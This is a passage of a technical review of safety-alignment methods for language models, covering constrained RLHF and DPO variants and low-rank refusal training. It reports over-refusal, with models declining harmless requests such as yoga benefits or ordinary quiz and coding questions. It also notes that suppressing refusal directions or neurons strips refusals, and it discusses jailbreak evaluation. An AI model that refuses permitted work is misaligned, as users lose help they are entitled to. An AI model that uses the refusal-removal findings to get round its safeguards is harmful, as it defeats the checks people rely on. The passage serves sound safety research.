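Costs of $-1$ and $-10$ both count as zero, so safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. The opening example has an average violation of $50/100 = 0.5$, which reaches zero only if no answer has a cost above zero. Peng and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ can grow without bound, this problem is equivalent to the strict one that Safe RLHF relaxed, in which every answer must have a cost of zero or less.

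During training, RePO splits each batch in two. Safe answers train the model on reward alone, and unsafe answers train it on the weighted mix of reward and cost from Safe RLHF. The penalty then follows

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\left\{\lambda_k + \alpha\,\overline{\max\{C,0\}},\; \lambda_{\max}\right\}$$

where the bar denotes the batch average. The penalty can rise but never fall. Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it from growing too fast to control, and with a cap the proof no longer applies exactly.

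| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | $-12.50$ | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | $-13.85$ | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | $-6.92$ | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | $-12.43$ | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 below the boundary, but nearly a quarter of its answers were above it. RePO made both the Llama and Alpaca models safer and gave them higher rewards than Safe RLHF did. The Llama comparison is more informative because the Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that others had already released.

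RePO still falls short of the strict goal. The cost model used in its training rated between 4% and 9% of its answers unsafe. GPT-4 rated many more unsafe, but on a mostly different set of prompts.

### Greater confidence in the average

A developer sees only a sample of answers, and a sample average can fall below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set, and trains under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

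$$\hat{\mu}_C + K\,\hat{s}_C \le \tau$$

where $\hat{\mu}_C$ and $\hat{s}_C$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the cost, $\tau$ is the limit, and $K$ grows with the confidence that the developer wants. The finished model then answers the $m$ test prompts and passes only if

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

with $t$ taken from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. The theorem states that the procedure will return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

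With $\delta = 0.1$, the opening example fails this test. Its standard deviation is 5.1, so the upper bound is $-0.49 + 1.29 \times 0.51 = +0.17$. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound falls to $-0.28$, so the model passes even with ten answers at $+50$. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, but the share of harmful answers stays the same.

The theorem also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when severe harm is rare. Suppose one answer in 100 has a cost of $+150$ and the rest have a cost of $-1$, for a true average of $+0.51$. A random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer, in which case every cost is $-1$ and the model passes. The error rate is therefore far above the promised 10%. Larger samples help, and the paper gives another bound that does not assume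 normality but requires costs to stay within a known range.

In 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 trials would succeed about 4% of the time, so the result supports the claim that the rate is at most 10%, though not by a wide margin. Every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a model that broke the limit.

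One experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, with a single run at each of five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, $-4$ and $-7$, but only HC-RLHF met $-9$ and $-12$. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. Safe RLHF also uses safety labels, which make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Without those labels, an average cost below zero does not show that HC-RLHF's answers are safe by the annotators' standard.

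### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all the costs from the new model with those from the starting model. Suppose each model writes 100 answers and a developer sorts each set from lowest to highest cost. The new model is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its cost is no higher than the starting model's at any rank. This comparison does not need a fixed zero, because it depends only on the differences between the two sets of costs.

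Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximises reward subject to

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\right\}dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, where ranks run from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest. The weight $w$ sets how much each rank counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The formula adds up the new model's improvements across ranks and ignores the ranks where the model got worse.

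With equal weights, this can be more permissive than a limit on the average. Suppose the starting model's answers all have a cost of 0, while the new model has 99 answers at $-11$ and one at $+150$. The measured improvement is $99 \times 11/100 = 10.89$, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$, the value Chittepu and colleagues use in their experiments. The average cost is $-9.39$, which would break the limit of $-10$ that they set for Safe RLHF. They acknowledge that the measure "does not by itself certify" dominance, but say that the ranks where the new model is worse typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

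Weights that emphasise the worst answers address this more directly. If only the worst 5% count, the same model improves by 11 on four answers and gets worse on one, for an average improvement of 8.8, and it fails. When dominance holds, RAD guarantees that the weighted average cost falls by at least $\kappa$. By choosing the weights, a developer can decide how much importance to give to rare, severe harm.

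They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers with those from Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Weighting | Safe according to cost model | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| One rank only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
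| Worst answers only | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Weight rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on the first measure, so equal weights brought no benefit. Counting only the worst answers gave the highest share of safe answers but reduced helpfulness, and its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between runs. The exponential weighting did better on HarmBench and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The benefit appears to come more from the extra weight on the worst answers than from comparing whole distributions.

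### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues call their method Certifiable Safe RLHF, which suggests a stronger limit than the one it imposes:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\left\{\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \ell,\; 0\right\}$$

The penalty depends on average harm, so with a limit of zero the opening example incurs no penalty. RePO applies the cut-off to each answer before averaging, which gives the same example a penalty of 0.5. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on the worst possible answer would make training brittle. RePO avoids that brittleness by averaging the violations instead of looking for the worst one.

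Another advantage of the fixed penalty is that its weight need not be exact. In the earlier example with two possible answers and a limit of $-1$, a plain weight on cost had to be 0.525. The fixed penalty disappears once the model meets the limit, so any weight above 0.525 gives an average cost of exactly $-1$.

The theorem behind the name guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 100. The proof assumes that the best permitted model has an average reward of at least zero. Learned rewards can be negative, and without that assumption the required weight doubles.

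In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and do not calculate $R_{\max}$. At a weight of 30, all answers fell within the safe region, but many became less helpful. In theory, extra weight should not make answers less helpful. The loss might come from noisy estimates of the average, which can trigger the penalty even when the true average is within the limit.

They also separated the effect of the penalty from that of the classifier used as a cost model, by having human judges rate answers from all four combinations.

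| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by about 6 points and the classifier alone by 11, but together they raised it by almost 30. One possible reason is that the classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, which limits how much harm a very safe answer can offset. If the average cost on this scale is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score above 0.5, whereas an average on the original cost scale guarantees no such limit.

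### Dropping reinforcement learning

Constrained DPO keeps the limit on the average but replaces reinforcement learning with DPO. It first trains a reward model and a cost model, then repeats four steps:

1. Score the answers already on file by $R - \lambda C$.
2. Relabel each pair according to the combined scores.
3. Train the language model on the new pairs with DPO.
4. Measure the average cost of its new answers and adjust $\lambda$.

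With a limit of zero, a Llama 2 7B model trained with the method had an average reward of 4.26, compared with 0.39 for Beaver-v1. Beaver-v1 started from an older base model, and its average cost of $-11.64$ was far below the limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid the extra models and repeated stages. Their paper, *SafeDPO*, returns to the strict goal and derives, "under mild assumptions", an equivalent objective that a developer can optimise directly.

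*BSO* explains why this works by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer. If an unsafe answer beats a safe one by 2 points of reward, any penalty above 2 reverses the preference, which is why SafeDPO swaps such pairs. As the penalty grows without bound, the best model's probability of giving an unsafe answer falls to zero. BSO's own training procedure also removes pairs in which both answers are unsafe, since the ideal model would give neither.

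SafeDPO adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \Delta\,(s_r - s_c)\right)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The margin applies only when the chosen answer $y_c$ is safe and the rejected answer $y_r$ is not. If the first two terms differ by 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13, but a margin of 5 raises it to 3.05, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart.

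Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO greatly improves safety with competitive helpfulness and works on models of up to 13 billion parameters. In their conference slides, they put its safety near 100%, but "at the cost of conservativeness". The strict guarantee applies to the ideal solution, but a real model learns from a finite set of labelled pairs and has to generalise to other answers.

Averages can also hide differences between types of harm. According to *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), training with a single safety score can produce a model that looks safe overall but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories. The paper's method gives each category its own adjustable margin.

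Dropping reinforcement learning does not remove the need for annotation. The methods differ in the judgements they use:

| Method | Comparisons of helpfulness | Comparisons of harm | Safe-or-unsafe labels | Separate cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, RePO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HC-RLHF, RAD | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
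| SafeDPO | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### What the guarantees depend on

In methods with a cost model, all the bounds apply to the cost model's scores. If the cost model misses a harmful answer, the language model can satisfy the bound and still cause harm. False alarms make the language model less helpful but do not weaken the protection.

Pandit and colleagues found very different errors in two cost models trained on the same Safe RLHF data. On 1,000 labelled answers, the original type of cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their classifier flagged only 22 safe answers but missed 8 unsafe ones. Even a low miss rate matters, because training rewards the language model for producing answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. SafeDPO has no cost model, but wrong safety labels affect its training directly.

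Pandit and colleagues also offer a guarantee for individual answers. The language model generates several candidates, and the system selects the one with the highest reward after a penalty for excess cost. If at least one candidate meets the limit and the penalty is large enough, the selected answer's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates for each, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe. This guarantee, too, concerns the scores, and the researchers acknowledge that more candidates may not lead to a better choice when the scores contain errors.

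An unchanged model can exceed a limit on average cost when it receives new kinds of prompts. Suppose its average cost is $-2$ on ordinary prompts and $+5$ on prompts with an unfamiliar disguise. If 10% of prompts are disguised, the overall average is $-1.3$, which meets a limit of zero. If 30% are disguised, the average is $+0.1$, which is above the limit.

The guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. The paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword them to evade detection, and it leaves both problems to future work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a similar warning about the prompts used to set its multiplier. Pandit and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may not stay safe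 as jailbreaks evolve.

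## Low-rank refusal training: safety as a small change to the weights

Low-rank refusal training freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small addition to them. It uses no cost model, multiplier or reinforcement learning, unlike Safe RLHF, which can change any of the weights to keep average harm below a set limit. Supporters argue that low-rank training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without weakening its other abilities.

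### The LoRA update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one vector, or list of numbers, into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), originally a way to save memory and computing time, replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. The number $r$ is the rank of the update, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each unit of rank adds 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers.

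| Training | Trainable numbers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an input $x$, the update adds $\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the output. Here $a \cdot x$ measures how far the input points along $a$, and the output moves along $b$ in proportion to it. For example, if $a = (0,1,0)$, $b = (2,0,1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the input $(5,3,1)$ gives $a \cdot x = 3$, so the output shifts by $(6,0,3)$. The input $(5,0,1)$ gives $a \cdot x = 0$, so the output doesn't change.

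A rank-1 update can therefore respond to only one feature of its input and push the output in only one direction. If harmful requests share a feature that harmless ones lack, such an update could make the model refuse the harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

### The safety tax

Interest in LoRA as a safety method grew out of a problem with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought about the request.

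| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model better at mathematics and science but much more likely to give harmful answers. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

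Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\{J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\; 0\}$$

One explanation for the tax is that the refusal data are worded differently from the model's own writing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rephrase the same thoughts and refusals in its own words before training, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, so most of the tax disappeared even though training could still change every weight. The share of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for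 the original text.

Huang and colleagues had suspected something similar. SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model, and training another DeepSeek model on it lowered that model's score by only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The training also did little for the model's safety, cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### The argument for changing fewer directions

LoRA's supporters offer another explanation, which is that full fine-tuning changes far more of the model than refusal requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, make the case in roughly three steps:

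1. A few directions inside the model govern whether it refuses.
2. A low-rank update can reach those directions.
3. Changing fewer directions leaves other abilities intact.

To see how much full fine-tuning changes, they measured the stable rank of the weight update in each layer of a model with 14 billion parameters. Stable rank is a count of directions that gives weak ones little weight:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

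where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values, the strengths of the update in its independent directions, from strongest to weakest. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal strengths give 3. For most layers the figure was between about 40 and 100. That is small for matrices with thousands of dimensions, but much more than a behaviour that depends on one or two directions should need.

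### How many directions govern refusal?

The main evidence that refusal depends on few directions comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, for harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a single direction. When they strengthened this direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests.

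Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike.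 The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused 30% to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. A small number of directions, even if not just one, therefore still seems a fair description of safety refusals.

These studies start from models that already refuse, so they show how to control refusal but not how large a weight change is needed to create it. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which had no safety training. The base version of Llama 3 8B already refused 48% of harmful requests in one test. Removing a set of neurons containing less than 1% of the model's parameters cut the refusal rate to zero. On their own, these neurons produced refusals to every request in the test, but all the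 requests were harmful, so the neurons may produce refusals to any request.

This suggests that safety training partly strengthens something pretraining has already created, which would explain why a small update can be enough. Xie and colleagues likewise found that ten examples could bring out refusal in a reasoning model. But refusal does not seem to depend on a fixed set of neurons. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the sets they found overlapped by only 26% on average. Restricting safety training to one such set produced safer models than ordinary safety training and preserved nearly all their other abilities. This supports the idea that a small change can be enough, although the restriction limited which neurons could change, not the rank of the update.

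### Rank 1 on three reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested LoRA on three DeepSeek reasoning models from January 2025, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on DirectRefusal, once with full fine-tuning for five passes over the data and once with rank-1 LoRA for ten. They measured safety on plain harmful requests from two datasets, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

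Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning lowered reasoning accuracy sharply, while LoRA kept it close to the original level. LoRA lowered accuracy slightly in some cases, such as for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, and the smallest model sometimes improved.

They then looked for the smallest update that would work, using the largest model:

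- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA.
- **Type of matrix.** Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector. Adding LoRA to the attention part brought no clear benefit. Within the MLP, training only the "up" matrix, which expands the vector, worked as well as training all three matrices, and better on programming. Training only the "down" matrix, which shrinks the vector again, worked noticeably worse.
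- **Layers.** The model has 48 layers. Training layers 17 to 32 gave results close to training all of them, while layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did worse. The last two ranges each share some layers with the middle range, so the comparison doesn't show exactly where the important layers are.

In the smallest successful version, one rank-1 update in each of 16 layers comes to about 300,000 trainable numbers, or 0.002% of the model.

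Full fine-tuning might have done better in these experiments with a lower learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods, and the two safety tax studies used the same rate. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose a rate 50 times lower for full fine-tuning because they found that high rates tend to make a model forget what it knew.

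Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which they considered out of scope because jailbreaks usually require additional defences such as filters. Their results therefore apply only to plainly worded harmful requests. This may also be why rank 1 was enough, since one feature might distinguish such requests from mathematics problems but miss a harmful request disguised as fiction.

### The theorem on excess rank

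To explain when LoRA should work, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a simpler system, a single matrix trained by linear regression. The matrix starts with perfect performance on a base task, which stands for reasoning. Training then fits it to a second task, which stands for safety. Let $C$ be the error of a matrix that always outputs zero.

With full fine-tuning, the matrix learns the safety task perfectly, but its error on the base task rises to at least $C$. It loses everything it had learned about the base task because the safety inputs contain some noise in the directions that the base task uses. Any response to that noise counts as an error, so training removes that response.

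LoRA has too little rank to do this. Suppose the safety task needs rank $r_s$ and the developer chooses a rank $r$ at least that large. The excess is $\Delta = r - r_s$, and the error on the base task is at most

$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{D}$$

plus a term that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. $D$ is the stable rank of the base task. Training first spends rank on learning the safety task, then uses what is left to delete the strongest directions of the base task. If the base task is spread over many directions, losing a few of them does little damage.

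If safety needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 8, the excess is 7. The error on the base task is then at most about 6% of $C$ when $D = 118.5$ and at most about 45% when $D = 15.5$. When $D = 1.2$, the bound is above $C$ and too weak to be useful. In simulations with these values of $D$, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a wide range of ranks worked for both tasks at 118.5, only a narrow range at 15.5, and none at 1.2.

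If the rank is too low, however, the update can't fully learn the safety task. The error on that task is at least $C(1 - r/D_s)$, where $r$ is the rank of the update and $D_s$ is the stable rank of the task. If the stable rank were 40, a rank-8 update would leave at least 80% of the error.

The theorem assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions, which is much of what LoRA's supporters need to show. The paper also doesn't measure $D$ for reasoning in a real model. It describes a high value as plausible because reasoning is complex.

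### Jailbreak data and instruction models

Mou and colleagues both trained and tested their models on jailbreaks. They used about 4,000 requests from the SafeEdit dataset, covering 15 types of attack, with safe answers written by GPT-4. The models were ordinary instruction models, which answer without a long chain of thought, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all released in 2024.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreaks, MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems. The mixed data combine the safety examples with three times as many general ones.

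| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Supervised, full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Supervised, full, mixed data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Supervised, LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 15.95% | 7.64 | 70.0% | 66.4% |
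| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95% | 7.66 | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data only | 29.40% | 7.71 | 70.2% | 71.6% |

Supervised LoRA training removed about four fifths of the successful attacks and lowered the MATH-500 score by one point. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so this drop could be due to chance. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped almost every attack but lowered the score by 11 points. Adding general data recovered only one of those points and let many more attacks succeed.

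DPO preserved abilities better than supervised training but gave much weaker protection. Mou and colleagues link this to DPO's smaller changes to the weights. The comparison is not quite even, because in full fine-tuning DPO used one pass over the data and supervised training used three.

Supervised LoRA training worked on the other models as well, though not always at so low a price:

| Model | Attack success, before and after | MMLU, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
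|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30% → 0.45% | 54.5% → 53.5% | 45.8% → 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.70% → 7.15% | 56.8% → 53.4% | 10.0% → 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55% → 6.10% | 75.5% → 73.3% | 74.8% → 71.0% |

The largest model's MATH-500 score fell more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's, so these results give no sign that larger models avoid this loss.

Some of the safety tax that LoRA avoids is over-refusal rather than lost ability, since the tax's formal definition counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU and Mistral 6.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so forgetting alone cannot explain these scores. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that the models often refused harmless questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused to write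 code.

Rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the protection, and very low ranks reduced general ability more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, by contrast, found that the lowest possible rank preserved reasoning best. The 14-billion-parameter model performed best at rank 16.

#### Adding protection in three rounds

Mou and colleagues divided the 15 attack types into three groups and added one group per round, to imitate repeated red-teaming like that behind the Beaver models. They compared supervised LoRA training with full fine-tuning by DPO.

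| Stage | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.05% | 70.4% | 18.30% | 54.5% |
| LoRA, round 1 | 32.55% | 70.2% | 10.80% | 54.1% |
| LoRA, round 2 | 21.70% | 70.0% | 5.75% | 53.5% |
| LoRA, round 3 | 14.55% | 69.8% | 1.50% | 53.7% |
| Full DPO, round 3 | 21.35% | 69.8% | 8.65% | 44.7% |

Protection improved in every round with little loss of knowledge. But three-round training left about twice as many successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B as training on all 15 types at once, and about three times as many on Llama. The two methods in the table differ in their training objective as well as in which weights can change, so LoRA may not account for the whole advantage.

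The steady improvement fits the argument from coverage, but each round added new examples along with new attack types, so the improvement could also come from the extra examples. Mou and colleagues note that they fixed their attacks in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to the trained model.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Mou and colleagues explain their results with geometry. A subspace is the set of vectors that a given group of directions can produce. If the safety update responds only to input directions that the original weights barely use, they argue, the two should not interfere. They took the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix, $V_0$, and of its update, $V_\Delta$, and computed

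$$V_\Delta^{\top} V_0$$

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between one direction from the update and one from the original matrix. A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 or $-1$ means they lie along the same line. The largest values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The LoRA figure is close to what chance would produce, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically 0.016, and the largest across all the matrices of a model like Llama 3.1 8B would be around 0.06. The result for full fine-tuning, whose updates overlapped heavily with the model's strongest directions, is more informative.

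Eight directions are also a small fraction of the thousands in the matrix. The original weights normally use every input direction to some extent, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them.

Other measurements support a narrower claim, that LoRA changes the model's processing selectively. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, perhaps partly because its learning rate was ten times higher. But it changed the activations less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates for finance and programming, each on 4,000 examples. Both damaged general abilities more than the safety update did and overlapped more with the original weights, so low rank alone does not protect general abilities.

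Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether less overlap helps. Penalizing overlap during training made no significant difference. They then removed the parts of a finished update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This weakened safety until they scaled up what was left. The scaled update did slightly better than plain LoRA on three reasoning tests and slightly worse on a fourth. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, removing it should have helped more.

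#### The case against a separate subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has its own set of directions. In five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the strongest directions of the weight change from safety training. They then fine-tuned each safety-trained model on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with random ones. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered far more for the harmful training.

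The researchers next mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the safety directions. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together, so the method could not remove one and keep the other.

They also measured how much two weight changes have in common:

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

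$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the strongest $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions of the two changes, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of their product. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same or one contains the other. Two random subspaces of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.02. In the models trained specifically for safety, the change from safety training overlapped most with the change from mathematics training, and much less with the change from harmful training.

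This does not contradict the measurements by Mou and colleagues, who compared a safety update only with the original weights. A safety update can avoid a model's strongest existing directions and still share directions with later training in mathematics. But the results of Ponkshe and colleagues undermine the idea that LoRA finds a region of the model reserved for safety.

LoRA's practical success does not depend on safety being separate from other skills in the weights. An update with few directions may do little damage for that reason alone, even if other skills use the same directions. Separation matters more to methods that try to protect safety during later training by filtering the weight change. *LSSF* (2026), for example, extracts a low-rank safety component and reports that this keeps models safe across several kinds of fine-tuning. *CSULoRA* (2026) finds that weakening the suspect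 parts of an update is more reliable than removing them completely. This fits the view that safety and other learning are entangled, since complete removal should work well if they were separate.

Some researchers have stopped relying on low rank to prevent interference and enforce the separation directly. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) collects a matrix's inputs on general tasks, $K$, and allows only gradients that satisfy

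$$\nabla_W J \cdot K = 0$$

where $J$ is the safety objective. A weight change $\Delta W$ built from such gradients also gives $\Delta W K = 0$, so $(W + \Delta W)K = WK$ and the matrix's outputs on those inputs stay the same. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which directions matter for general abilities from a small set of reference examples, then removes those directions from each safety update. Both methods need general data, which LoRA refusal training does not. If safety and useful learning share directions, they must also give up some of the safety update to protect everything else.

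### Why LoRA failed on a smaller model

The two LoRA studies got different results on instruction models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse, but LoRA did not give a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They conclude that the method suits reasoning models in particular. Mou and colleagues found a good trade-off on instruction models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but did not test reasoning models.

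| | Failed on | Worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion | 7 to 14 billion |
| Training requests | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks of 15 types |
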